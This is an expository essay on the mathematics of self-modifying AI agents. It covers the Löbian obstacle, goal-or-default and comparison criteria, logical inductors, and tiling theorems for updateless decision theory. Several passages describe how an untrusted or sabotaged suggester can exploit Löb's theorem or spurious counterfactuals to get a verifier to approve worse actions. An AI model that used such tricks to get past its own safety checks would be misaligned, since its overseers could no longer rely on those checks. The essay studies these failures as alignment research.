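A parent could require its child's criterion to match its own, symbol for symbol. This would keep B out of the criterion, but the child's search procedure could still propose only odd numbers, with the same result. The strict rule would have stopped both, since a parent that must prove G cannot approve a child that might never act. The goal-or-default criterion allows children that never succeed because it no longer requires the parent to know that its child will succeed.

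### Why self-modification gets no rule of its own

One might hope to avoid the loss of logical strength by giving self-modification a separate rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe one with two parts:

- An external action, one that affects the outside world, must provably achieve the goal.
- An internal action, one that changes the agent itself, must provably leave it in a state in which it performs an action only if it has proved that the action satisfies this same two-part rule.

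An agent with this rule can approve a copy of its own program, because it has to show only that the new version will keep the rule, which it can see from the code. It doesn't need the soundness schema, since it never has to conclude that what the new version proves is true. Some self-referential conditions let an agent approve everything, but this rule still requires a proof that an external action achieves the goal.

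Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject this solution because it requires a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. They want an agent to treat itself as part of the world, which they call the *naturalistic principle*. If you want a road to a certain city, you might attach stronger arms to yourself to lift the paving stones. They suggest that this is a special case of building a new creature with similar goals and stronger arms, then replacing yourself with it. If self-modification is one way of building an agent, there is little reason to judge it by a different standard than other ways of building one.

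The boundary between the agent and the outside world also causes practical problems. A new processor is an outside object until the agent plugs it in, when it becomes part of the agent, so it is unclear which half of the rule applies. An agent whose rule forbids some change to its own code might build a device that makes the change from outside. An agent that may freely copy itself into its own memory would need a proof that the goal will be achieved before it built the same program out of transistors outside itself, and it would then meet the Löbian obstacle again.

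Yudkowsky raised the same objection in the discussion of *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. Some readers proposed programs for Fallenstein's game that refer to their own source code, a technique called quining. The simplest version doubles if it can prove that the next program is equivalent to itself, and otherwise takes the winnings. It can accept copies of itself for as long as the game lasts, without using weaker and weaker theories. Wei Dai extended the idea so that a program also accepts versions of itself that search for longer proofs. Yudkowsky replied that he and Herreshoff had considered such methods, and that all of them treated "modify self" and "do something in environment" differently. He argued that with a privileged rule for copies, one can no longer describe desirable actions simply by their predicted consequences.

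He also argued that the hard case is a parent that does not know exactly what its child will do. Another participant answered with a version of the game in which each program receives the next one in encrypted form, and decryption takes longer in every round. The first program can't compute the moves of most of its successors in the time it has, but the quining solution still works once it includes a decryption step. This answers the point about prediction, at least for the game, but not the objection to the boundary. Fallenstein's game has no outside world in which a program could build anything, so the two ways of making a successor never differ. Yudkowsky still thought quining approaches were worth exploring, since they might get closer to a solution than methods without self-reference.

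## 2013: A fixed threshold of expected utility, and later work on trust under uncertainty

An agent that must prove "∅ or G" can never take a risk, not even on the guesser that is right 99.9% of the time. Near the end of their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff loosen the rule by replacing G with a condition on expected utility. The agent may perform an action if it has proved that the action leads either to the default outcome or to an expected utility above a fixed threshold, such as $20. The guesser would pass with a threshold of $15, since it has an expected utility of about $18.98.

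The agent still relies on proofs, but its theorems are now about probabilities, such as "given what I have observed, the expected utility of b is $30". To state them, it needs a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, which its designers have to supply. As before, the default outcome is acceptable whatever it is worth.

A sentence like G describes an outcome, whereas an expected utility describes a gamble before anyone knows the result. The difference matters when a parent builds a child. Suppose the child will do nothing on half of all occasions and take a gamble worth $30 on the others. If doing nothing is worth $0, building the child is worth $15 on average, which is below the $20 threshold, although the child never breaks the rule. The parent can approve the child only if the rule applies separately to each situation the child may face, so that in each one either the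 default outcome results or the expected utility given the facts of that situation exceeds $20. Parent and child then have to agree on which facts count, and the child will usually know more when it acts than the parent does when building it.

### A suggester that has seen the coin

Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and an action pays $50 if it landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. The verifier has not seen the coin, so it calculates the action's expected value as half of $50 plus half of $10, or $30. This exceeds a threshold of $20, and would also exceed one of $25. The suggester has seen the coin, and it proposes the action only when the coin landed tails. Each time the agent acts, it has a valid proof that the expected utility is $30, but it receives $10.

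Over 100 tosses the suggester makes about 50 proposals. The verifier calculates an expected total of $1,500 for them, but they bring in $500. The agent still does better than if it had done nothing, but only because of the payoffs in this example. If the action paid $60 on heads and cost $10 on tails, its expected value would be $25 and it would pass, and the same suggester could make the agent lose $10 every time it acted.

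An agent that must prove "∅ or G" is safe from this, as it was from the saboteur in the register puzzle. It would have to prove that the action pays more than $20 on both heads and tails, and no such proof exists, because the action pays only $10 on tails.

The theorem about the expected payment is also true. Given no information about the toss, the expected payment is $30, and this remains true after the coin has landed tails. But it is no longer the relevant number. A probability is always relative to some body of information, and the verifier uses the wrong one if it ignores the fact that somebody chose to make this proposal at this moment.

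A verifier could take that fact into account. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two possibilities: the suggester proposes the action only on tails, or it proposes the action every time. A proposal then lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3 and the value of the action from $30 to about $23, which still passes. The verifier would refuse only if it assigned a probability of two thirds or more to the first possibility. This requires a good model of the suggester, but the two parts were separated so that the suggester could be a program that nobody understands.

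Unlike the logical rule, the threshold rule therefore requires the assumption that the suggester does not choose its proposals using relevant information that the verifier lacks. Under this assumption, the fact that an action was proposed is not evidence against it, and a parent that trusts its child's verifier can trust the child's average results. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe their extension to probabilities as very crude and leave open which criterion is right for such agents.

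The assumption is hard to satisfy even when nobody is trying to fool the verifier. A suggester that searches a million actions for one with high expected utility will tend to find actions that the verifier overrates, because the search selects for high estimates. The harder it searches, the more its proposals depend on the verifier's mistakes.

### Why a fixed bar is a poor standard

If the verifier can also see the coin, the agent takes the action on heads, when it is worth $50. On tails the action is worth $10, which is below the threshold, so the agent does nothing and earns nothing. It averages $25 per toss. An agent whose verifier cannot see the coin, but whose suggester is honest, takes the action every time and averages $30. The better-informed agent earns less because its rule makes it turn down the $10 on tails.

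A fixed bar can also be too low. Suppose a plan is available that is worth 10¹⁶, in whatever units the designers use, and they have set the bar at a fifth of that, 2·10¹⁵. Consider a mixture that carries out the plan with a probability of 30%, does nothing with a probability of 60%, and with the remaining 10% causes a loss as large as the plan's gain:

0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2·10¹⁵

The mixture meets the threshold exactly, and a slightly lower chance of disaster would put it above. The agent could carry out the good plan with certainty, but its rule gives it no reason to prefer that to a one in ten chance of catastrophe. It is unlikely to invent such a lottery itself, but it could accept one from a careless suggester, or build a child agent that would. Even a 40% chance of the loss would be acceptable if the agent carried out the plan the rest of the time.

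The designers might try to choose a better threshold. If they set it at 10¹⁶, the agent has to carry out the plan without wasting anything. If they overestimate what is possible and set it at 2·10¹⁶, no action passes and the agent stays with its default forever. To choose well, they would have to know beforehand how well the agent can do, and they probably want to build it because they don't know that.

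A fixed threshold can also cause a problem when the default is valuable. Suppose that leaving things alone would bring in $100 and the threshold is $20. The agent may replace this default with an action worth $30, because the rule treats the default outcome as acceptable but doesn't require other actions to match it. The agent is therefore no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as its default.

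The threshold can instead be set at the value of the default, which gives the comparison criterion. The designers then don't have to guess a number. The agent in the coin example would accept $10 over nothing, and the agent with the $100 default would refuse the $30. But this doesn't rule out the lottery. If the default is to do nothing, the lottery is worth 2·10¹⁵ more than the default, so it passes. It fails only if the agent has already adopted the plan worth 10¹⁶ as its new default, as a meliorizing agent would if it found that plan first. The agent must also prove something about the value of its default, which a fixed threshold doesn't require.

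### Löb's theorem and degrees of belief

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's threshold agent reasons about probabilities but is certain of its theorems, so the Löbian obstacle fully applies to it. An agent could instead be uncertain about mathematical statements, including statements about its own reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of reasoning.

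Take a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, and replace "T proves φ" with "the system gives φ a probability of at least 90%". The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that if the system can prove "if I give φ at least 90%, then φ is true", it can prove φ. A contradiction ⊥ is a counterexample:

1. The system proves that ⊥ is false.
2. It can therefore prove that it gives "not ⊥" a probability of at least 99%.
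3. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives ⊥ at most 1%.
4. The sentence "I give ⊥ at least 90%" is then provably false, and a false sentence implies anything. So the system proves "if I give ⊥ at least 90%, then ⊥ is true".

Unlike an ordinary theory, this system can prove that it does not believe a contradiction. If the counterpart of Löb's theorem held, the system would therefore have to prove ⊥, so the counterpart is false as long as the system is consistent.

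This works only if such a system exists, and a system that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot. Consider the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 30%". If the system gives it 30% or more, the sentence is false, and if it gives less, the sentence is true. A system that knew its own probabilities exactly would know which case held, so it would have to give the sentence 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, which is a contradiction either way. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a system can avoid the contradiction if it knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be as small as one likes but not zero. The same margin blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem. However, their argument shows only that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, and no computer could calculate it.

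Armstrong removed an objection to trust between similar agents, but he did not prove that any agent would build another like itself. His argument also does not give the agent a reason to act or to refrain, so a designer could use it with or without a default action, and later researchers left the default out.

### What went wrong with logical inductors in 2018

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *logical induction*, a method that a computer could in principle carry out. It treats the probability of each mathematical sentence as a price in a market and sets the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The prices may be inaccurate at first, but they improve over time, and the system learns a good deal about its own prices.

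Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on logical induction, found a limited tiling result for such agents in 2018. His agent chooses action 0 or 1 on each of infinitely many turns, always taking the one with the higher expected utility. Its utility depends on the whole sequence of choices, but later choices matter less and less, so a long enough initial sequence determines the total almost exactly. The agent can also let another program choose its next few actions. Eisenstat showed that, in the long run, the agent expects to gain nothing by handing over control, even after utility is rescaled to keep the differences from shrinking to zero.

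The proof that the agent learns to trust itself holds only for programs whose choices it can work out in advance. A program that used observations of the environment or market prices would be too complicated. The proof therefore doesn't cover the agents that the Vingean principle was about, which nobody can fully predict.

The agent also trusts itself only for a fixed number of steps. The argument extends this trust one step at a time, and each extension needs the agent's estimates to have settled sufficiently. If the number of steps grows with time, new estimates keep arriving that haven't settled. The agent is like someone who could reach a distant island by swimming steadily, but who stays on the beach because she isn't quite sure, for any given stroke, that she will keep swimming.

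An agent gets no evidence about what would have followed from actions it never takes, so a wrong belief about them can last forever. Rewriting its own code is an extreme case, because the agent has no experience of the results before its first rewrite and may no longer exist to learn from them afterwards.

The proof also assumes that, even after another program has chosen a few of the agent's past actions, the agent expects "whatever I choose next" to be worth as much as the best specific action. This is a strong assumption, and it would fail in an environment that predicted the agent's choice and punished it. The agent in Eisenstat's result has no default action. It instead compares handing over control with its own way of choosing, which it may never have shown to be good.

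### Agents that do not want to change themselves

As late as August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he knew of no tiling theorem for *updateless decision theory* (UDT), the theory he favoured. *Understanding Trust*, which he co-wrote, supplies some, presented as mathematical sketches. It asks whether an agent that simply maximizes expected utility would ever strictly prefer to change its own later behaviour, whereas a proof-based agent asks whether it may build a successor. If the agent would never prefer such a change, the paper says that it trusts its later self.

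Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything about its situation. In a standard example, Omega, a perfect predictor of people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, provided you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. Under most decision theories, you should keep your $10 once the coin has landed heads. An agent that followed one of those theories would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay. A UDT agent would pay anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

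Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, makes a single choice of a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. Here Demski and colleagues need only one assumption, which they call Policy Fairness: the agent's payoff depends only on what it does, not on how it came to do it. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. Under this assumption the two are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers the first. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, which no realistic agent could do, and so never has to trust a later decision.

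The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, so its choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first time, though it is told which time it is. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, then red is worth $4 and green is worth $2, so it presses red. An agent that foresaw this would have a good reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good by itself. They then criticize their own proof because the agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

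Their main theorem gives the agent something to reason about. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A self-modifying action is worth the same as pretending to perform it and then giving the fixed response anyway. The authors' example is a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits.
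- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The agent expects the response that its own calculation will pick out to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name now.
- *Action Coordination.* The response that looks best when the agent considers the other observation alone is also the best one to combine with its present action.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will tell it to do.

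Write V(x) for the expected utility the agent assigns to doing x. Let m be a self-modifying action that fixes the response r. The proof runs as follows:

1. V(m) = V(pretend to do m, and respond with r), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair of an ordinary action now and a response at the other observation, since the pair in line 1 is one of the candidates.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the value of the best pair is at most that of the best ordinary action now together with "whatever response my calculation picks out".
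4. By Action Coordination, the calculation picks out the response that UDT 1.0 would choose anyway. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already takes it for granted that it will give that response.
5. So V(m) is at most the value of the best ordinary action.

Suppose the robot will reach a fork tomorrow, and it now thinks the left road is worth 8 and the right road 5. It could solder its circuits today so that it must turn left. If it trusts its calculation, it expects to do at least as well by leaving its circuits alone, and it may do better if it learns overnight that the left road has flooded. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will take the right road by mistake, leaving them alone is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4, so it solders them to get the 8 it expects from the left road.

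Most of the difficulty is therefore in the third assumption, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption closely resembles the one Eisenstat's result starts from. The earlier proof required the agent to predict another program's moves. In the new one, the agent still has to know how good a later move will be, but not which move it is.

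None of these theorems involves a default action. The nearest thing to one is the best action that leaves the agent as it is, and the agent can depart from that without proving anything. So a proof-based agent that can't justify trusting its successor stays with its default, whereas an expected-utility agent that can't justify trusting its later self may rewrite itself at once. The theorem also allows ties, so an agent that finds a rewrite exactly as good as leaving itself alone may go ahead, unless its designers bring back a small default by adding a rule that breaks ties in favour of no change.

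The agent preserves its way of choosing, whatever its goals are. If its utility function leaves out something its designers care about, its later versions will leave it out too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies systems that accept only verified changes to themselves. In one of its results, performance on the true objective falls because the score is an imperfect proxy for it, even though the system never changes its goals.

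### Work since the 2025 theorems

*Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had objected in 2013 to any such boundary between changing oneself and acting on the world. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, removes the boundary by having the agent assign every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. A robot might damage its processor by lifting a heavy stone, for example, so it has to weigh that risk along with the action's other effects. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update* of January 2026, Demski calls the change an incremental improvement.

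Later in 2026, while still working towards another tiling theorem, he wrote *Coherent Care*, which describes a drawback of UDT that bears on all these results. A UDT agent judges its actions by its *prior*, the probabilities it started with, and the decision problem doesn't specify these. The difficulty is worse for an agent that is also uncertain about mathematics. The early prices of a logical inductor can be almost anything, so an agent that used them as its prior would be committing itself based on beliefs it formed before it had time to think.

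An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. It shows that if the agent overrates the best pair, so that the third line of the proof holds only up to an error ε, the error does not grow in the remaining lines. The agent then prefers a self-modification to its best ordinary action by at most ε. The manuscript also argues that the agent's average error tends to zero if it faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the results.

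This requires further assumptions. In one version of the result, the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary action and response infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It can do this without irreversibly changing itself, by pretending to make a change and then giving the response that the change would have fixed. The manuscript still assumes that each self-modification fixes a single response.

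An average that tends to zero is also a weak guarantee for a decision that cannot be undone. An agent could strongly prefer to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and its average preference would still tend to zero. Acting on that preference once would be enough to make an irreversible change, and the agent has no default action to fall back on until its estimates improve.

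## 2014: Comparing an action's utility with that of the default

Fallenstein and Soares's comparison criterion requires every action to have at least as much utility as the default, instead of at least a fixed amount. With some defaults, the agent can almost never prove that an action meets this criterion. The AGI-14 conference on artificial general intelligence accepted their paper in May 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014).

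### An agent inside its environment

Standard models of ideal agents, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, put the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent receives observations and sends back actions, and nothing in the world can affect the program that chooses them. A real AI runs on a computer that somebody can open, damage or reprogram. It may also have reason to spread itself over many machines, so that no single machine is the agent.

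In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model without this separation, called *space-time embedded intelligence*. In their model, the environment determines probabilistically which program the agent runs next, given the programs it has run so far. The best program is the one with the highest expected total reward among those short enough for the machine that first runs them. In Orseau and Ring's view, people trying to build a general AI face exactly this task of choosing a program. Fallenstein and Soares add that an AI faces the same task when it decides what its next version should be.

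AIXI assumes that its later selves will maximize expected utility, but an embedded agent needs a reason to think that its later selves will behave well, because they are objects in the world like any others.

Fallenstein and Soares simplify the model to a single decision. The agent makes one observation o and picks one action a, each from a finite list. Picking an action includes choosing the agent's next program. A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of choosing a after seeing o. This function contains nearly everything the agent believes about the world, including what its next program will do.

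The default, called the fallback policy and written π_fb, is a rule that assigns one action to each observation. It need not be "do nothing". For example, a robot's default might be to drive to its charger when the battery is low and to stand still otherwise.

### At least as good, or strictly better

For an observation o, the suggester must prove this sentence about its proposed action a:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o))

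Fallenstein and Soares borrow Schmidhuber's name for it, the target theorem, but his usual version has > where theirs has ≥. Kumar and Fallenstein later wrote the criterion for use with a theorem prover as

u(h(π, a)) ≥ u(h(default))

Here the next program π is separate from the action a rather than part of it, h gives the history of the world that follows from a choice, and u gives the utility of that history. The inequality is again weak, so a tie is enough.

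Under the weak version, an agent may swap its program for another that does exactly as well, then swap back, as often as the suggester likes, because it loses nothing by its own utility function. But it may make a change that it can't undo, for no gain, and if the designers forgot to include wear on the machine in the utility function, the swaps will wear the machine out. An agent with the strict version keeps its current program when there is a tie. The strict version rules out most of the successors that the agent would have reason to want, though it looks more prudent.

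Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system uses an absolute standard instead. They write Safe(t, v) for the claim that version v, along with any later versions it lets in, behaves safely for t updates. Proving this doesn't require an estimate of how well the system would do by keeping its present version. But an update could delete every useful feature and still pass, provided it left the protected file alone. The comparison criterion would count the lost features against the update, as long as the utility function gives them some value.

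### Ways of proving the comparison

The most direct way to compare an action with the default is to calculate the utility of each. An agent can do this if, for example, the default is to switch off and the action earns a known sum. Under the Vingean principle, it can't do this when the action is to build a smarter successor, because it can't work out in advance exactly what the successor will do.

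The agent can use bounds instead of exact values. It picks a number c, then proves that the action is worth at least c and that the default is worth at most c. For example, a machine may not be able to calculate exactly what a repair is worth, but it may still be able to prove that the repair is worth at least 0.6 and that staying unrepaired is worth at most 0.5. Any c from 0.5 to 0.6 then works.

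Fallenstein and Soares use a third kind of proof, which needs neither the values nor any number between them. It relies on the structure of the successor. Suppose the action a installs a successor that also has a suggester, a verifier and a default. The value of a then breaks down according to what the successor might see:

EU(o, a) = P(∗) · E∗ + the sum, over every possible o′, of P(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

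- P(o′) is the probability that the successor's observation will be o′.
- π′(o′) is the action that the successor will choose in that case, and EU′ gives the value of this action.
- ∗ is the event that the successor never gets to observe and act as its program prescribes, perhaps because somebody has damaged the computer. P(∗) is its probability, and E∗ is the expected utility if it happens.

The parent has to prove two things about this sum:

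- *The new default is good enough.* If the successor took its default action after every observation, the sum would still be at least EU(o, π_fb(o)), the value of the parent's own default.
- *The successor never does worse than its default.* For every o′, the action the successor actually chooses is worth at least its default action for o′.

Some invented numbers show how the two fit together. Suppose the successor will see clear weather with a probability of 0.5 and fog with 0.4, and will break down with 0.1. Its default action is worth 0.6 in clear weather and 0.4 in fog, and a breakdown is worth 0.2. With default actions throughout, the sum is

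0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48

If the parent's own default is worth 0.45, the successor's default, worth 0.48, is good enough. The successor may depart from its default only for an action at least as good, so installing it is worth at least 0.48. If it finds an action worth 0.9 in clear weather, installing it is worth 0.63, but the parent doesn't need to know this to install it.

The Löbian obstacle arises when the parent tries to prove that the successor never does worse than its default, because the parent must believe whatever the successor's verifier accepts. The claim about the new default doesn't require trusting proofs, and it is usually easy to establish if both defaults are to stand still.

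The inequality no longer holds if installing the successor uses up more utility than the new default adds. Suppose installation uses up 0.05. The sum then falls to 0.43, which is less than 0.45, so the proof fails. The successor may well go on to gain many times that amount, but the structural argument includes only the utility of its default, whatever its abilities. To justify a larger loss, the parent would need to prove a higher lower bound on the successor's utility, for example by proving that the successor will solve a particular problem.

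The same limit explains why strictness matters. If installing the successor loses no utility and the defaults are equally good, the argument proves only that the successor is at least as good as the parent's default. An agent with the strict criterion would therefore reject a better suggester in this case, unless it could prove that the suggester will find an improvement.

The structural argument works because the successor only has to meet a threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that the results on trusting a later self cover only limited ways of deciding, such as satisficing with a threshold. The usual theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If such an agent knows that its later self will act rationally, it already knows exactly what that self will do.

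### A button and a lever

The following example is not from the literature. A machine has access to the same two devices every day, a button and a lever, but it can use only one of them, and only once. Pressing the button gives a utility of 0.9, whatever the day. Pulling the lever gives 1 if a certain 100,000-digit number N is prime and 0 if it isn't, and nobody has worked out which. If the machine never uses either device, it gets 0.

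Suppose first that the default is to shut down for good, which is worth 0. Pressing the button is worth 0.9, so it passes under either version of the criterion. Pulling the lever passes under the weak version, because its utility can't be below 0. A poor suggester could therefore propose the lever, and the machine might get 0 when it could have had 0.9. Under the strict version, the lever passes only with a proof that N is prime.

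Now suppose that the default is to keep running and decide again tomorrow, with the same program and the same default. The default's utility is then whatever utility the machine eventually gets. To press the button today, the machine must prove that this is at most 0.9. It knows that no outcome has utility above 1, and it could reduce this bound to 0.9 by proving that N is not prime, or that no later version of itself will pull the lever.

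If N is prime and tomorrow's suggester can prove it, running on may really be worth 1, and the machine is right not to press. But if no suggester ever finds the proof, the machine may run on for ever and get 0. Today's machine cannot tell these cases apart.

The machine can learn from the verifier's code that a later version acts only on a proof that its action is at least as good as continuing to run. This gives a lower bound on the utility that later versions get, but not an upper bound. An upper bound would require a limit on what the suggester can find, and the designers set no such limit. Trust in its successors wouldn't provide one either. Even if the machine could prove the whole soundness schema for their theory, which would remove the Löbian obstacle, it would learn only that later versions do at least as well as their defaults.

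The machine might instead try to prove that no proof about the lever will ever be found. Suppose the lever depends on a sentence that T, the machine's theory, can neither prove nor refute, rather than on N. Then no later version will have a valid proof that the lever yields 1, but T can't prove this. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T would also be proving its own consistency, which a consistent theory can't do. As far as T can establish, a later suggester may find a contradiction in T and use it to make the verifier accept the lever.

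Fallenstein and Soares make this argument about the Gödel machine, whose default is also to go on running. An inconsistent machine might accept any action, including the best one. A machine that can't rule out its own inconsistency therefore can't rule out that running on will lead to the best result, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better. An action can still meet the weak criterion if it provably achieves the best possible result, as the plan that saves all 7 billion people did. If somebody proves that N is prime, pulling the lever meets the criterion, since no action can yield more than 1.

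A deadline helps only on the last day. Suppose the machine will be scrapped after ten days. On the tenth day, running on is worth 0, so pressing the button passes the test. On the ninth day, running on is worth whatever the tenth day's version gets. That version may pull the lever, so the upper bound is still 1 and pressing fails. The machine therefore has to wait until the tenth day to take a reward that was available from the start.

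### Can Löb's theorem supply the ceiling?

Suppose now that the machine has no separate suggester and does its own searching. It finds a proof whenever one exists, which no real computer could do, and it always considers the button before the lever. Every later version has the same program, and every day is alike. Let C be the sentence "on every day, running on is worth at most 0.9". This is the ceiling that the machine needs, and it can get it as follows:

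1. Suppose T proves C. Tomorrow's version will then find a proof that pressing is at least as good as running on, because its search misses nothing. It will press, because it considers the button first.
2. The same is true on every day, so running on is always worth exactly 0.9.
3. Since 0.9 is at most 0.9, C is true.
4. T can carry out these steps by reading the machine's program, so T ⊢ □C → C. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ C.

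The machine therefore has the proof it needs and presses the button today. It could not do this under the strict criterion. If T proved that continuing to run is always worth less than 0.9, tomorrow's version would press the button and get exactly 0.9, so T would have proved something false. The strict version could use the argument only if the button's reward fell slightly each day, because pressing today would then be better than pressing tomorrow.

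However, the same argument works for the lever if the machine considers the lever first. Let D be the sentence "on every day, the utility of continuing to run is at most the utility of pulling the lever". If T proves D, tomorrow's version of the machine will pull the lever, so the two utilities are equal and D is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves D. The machine therefore pulls the lever on the first day without knowing anything about N. If N is not prime, it gets 0 when it could have had 0.9 for certain.

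This proof is correct. The machine has done no worse than it would have by continuing to run, because tomorrow's version would have pulled the same lever. The criterion only prevents an agent from doing worse than its default, and here the default is as bad as the action. Löb's theorem does set an upper limit, then, but that limit depends on the order of the search and not on what the devices could have yielded.

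The derivation follows the pattern of one in *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) for an agent that compares all its actions with each other. Benson-Tilsen marks two steps with an asterisk. Both infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it, which is valid only if the agent knows a good deal about its search order.

With an untrusted suggester, this step normally fails. The verifier's code guarantees that if a later version acts, a proof exists, but applying Löb's theorem requires the converse, that if a proof exists, the later version acts on it. The suggester may never find the proof about the button, or it may find that proof but submit one about the lever instead. If the suggester were a short program that tried the button first, T could prove the missing step from the suggester's code. But the two parts were separated to allow a suggester that nobody can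 predict.

A saboteur could still use the argument. He writes a very simple suggester that looks for a proof of D and proposes the lever if it finds one. Since the suggester is part of the machine's program, T can prove facts about it, so the argument's steps hold and the verifier accepts the lever. This works because the default includes his suggester, so making tomorrow's choice worse lowers the standard that today's choice has to meet. If the default were instead to press the button tomorrow, whatever the suggester proposed, continuing to run would be worth 0.9, and a sound T could not prove that a worthless lever is as good.

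### Reasoning about an action the agent will not take

When an agent departs from its default, it compares its action with one it doesn't take. This comparison is awkward in ordinary logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If an agent can prove that it won't press a button, it can also prove both "if I press the button, I get a million dollars" and "if I press the button, I get nothing", so neither sentence gives any information about what pressing the button would do.

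Benson-Tilsen shows how this can lead an agent to make the wrong choice. Vladimir Slepnev had described the basic agent in 2011. It has the source code of its whole world, itself included, and for each action it looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get u". It then takes the action with the highest u. The world here pays 5 for one action and 10 for another. Suppose the agent always finds a proof if there is one, and that it stops at the first payoff it can prove for each action. For the action worth 10, it tries 0 before it tries 10. For the action worth 5, it tries 5 first. It then goes wrong as follows:

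1. Suppose T proves that the agent won't take the 10.
2. T then also proves "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0", since the condition is false. The agent finds this proof and stops there.
3. For the other action, the agent finds the correct payoff of 5. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the 5 and so doesn't take the 10.
4. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if "the agent won't take the 10" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves that the agent won't take the 10.

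The agent therefore takes the 5. Everything it has proved is true, including the sentence that it would get 0 if it took the 10, which is true because it doesn't take the 10. Benson-Tilsen calls such sentences *spurious counterfactuals*.

Slepnev's agent has no default, but the same problem threatens a criterion that compares an action with the default using sentences of this kind. Suppose a verifier accepts an action b given proofs of "if I do b, I get x" and "if I take the default, I get y", where x is at least y. Let the default be worth 0.5 and b worth 0. A hostile suggester looks for a proof of "if the agent takes the default, it gets 0" and proposes b if it finds one. If T proves that the agent does b, T also proves that the agent doesn't take the default, and the suggester's sentence follows. The suggester then finds the proof, and the agent does b. T can prove this implication, so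 by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent does b. The agent therefore gets 0 instead of 0.5, even though the verifier checked every line correctly and T contains no false theorem.

This trick doesn't work against Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's goal-or-default criterion, which requires a proof about the proposed action b: "if I do b, the result is ∅ or G". That statement could be vacuously true only if the agent didn't do b. But the agent does b as soon as the verifier accepts the proof, so a sound theory can't have proved that it wouldn't. The comparison criterion is vulnerable because it also requires a proof about the default action, which the agent won't take once the verifier accepts the proof.

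Fallenstein and Soares avoid the trap because EU is a function that assigns a value to every pair of an observation and an action, whether or not the agent takes that action. If the definition gives the default a value of 0.5, a consistent T can't prove that the value is 0, even if it proves that the agent will do something else. In the example of the button and the lever, the value of continuing to run has to be a function of this kind, giving what a machine with this program would get from tomorrow on.

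The designers then have to specify what would happen if the agent did something that it may be certain not to do. This can be hard when other parts of the world respond to the agent's program as well as to its behaviour, as a predictor or a copy of the agent might. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar remedy, asking what utility *any* program that took the action would get. This gives the right values in a world that responds only to behaviour. Benson-Tilsen sets it aside because the research is meant to help understand agents that recognize copies of themselves by logical deduction, and these agents have to reason about their own program in particular.

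Vladimir Nesov suggested a different repair for Slepnev's agent, known as *playing chicken with the universe*. Before looking for payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so a sound theory can't contain one, and the agent never reaches the supposition that starts the trap. Benson-Tilsen finds that the agent can get the same protection by starting its search for each action with the highest payoff imaginable. If T proved that the agent won't take the 10, the agent would find a proof of "if I take the 10, I get the highest payoff" and take the 10, which would make T wrong. For agents of this class that know their search order, no other order guarantees the best choice in every world.

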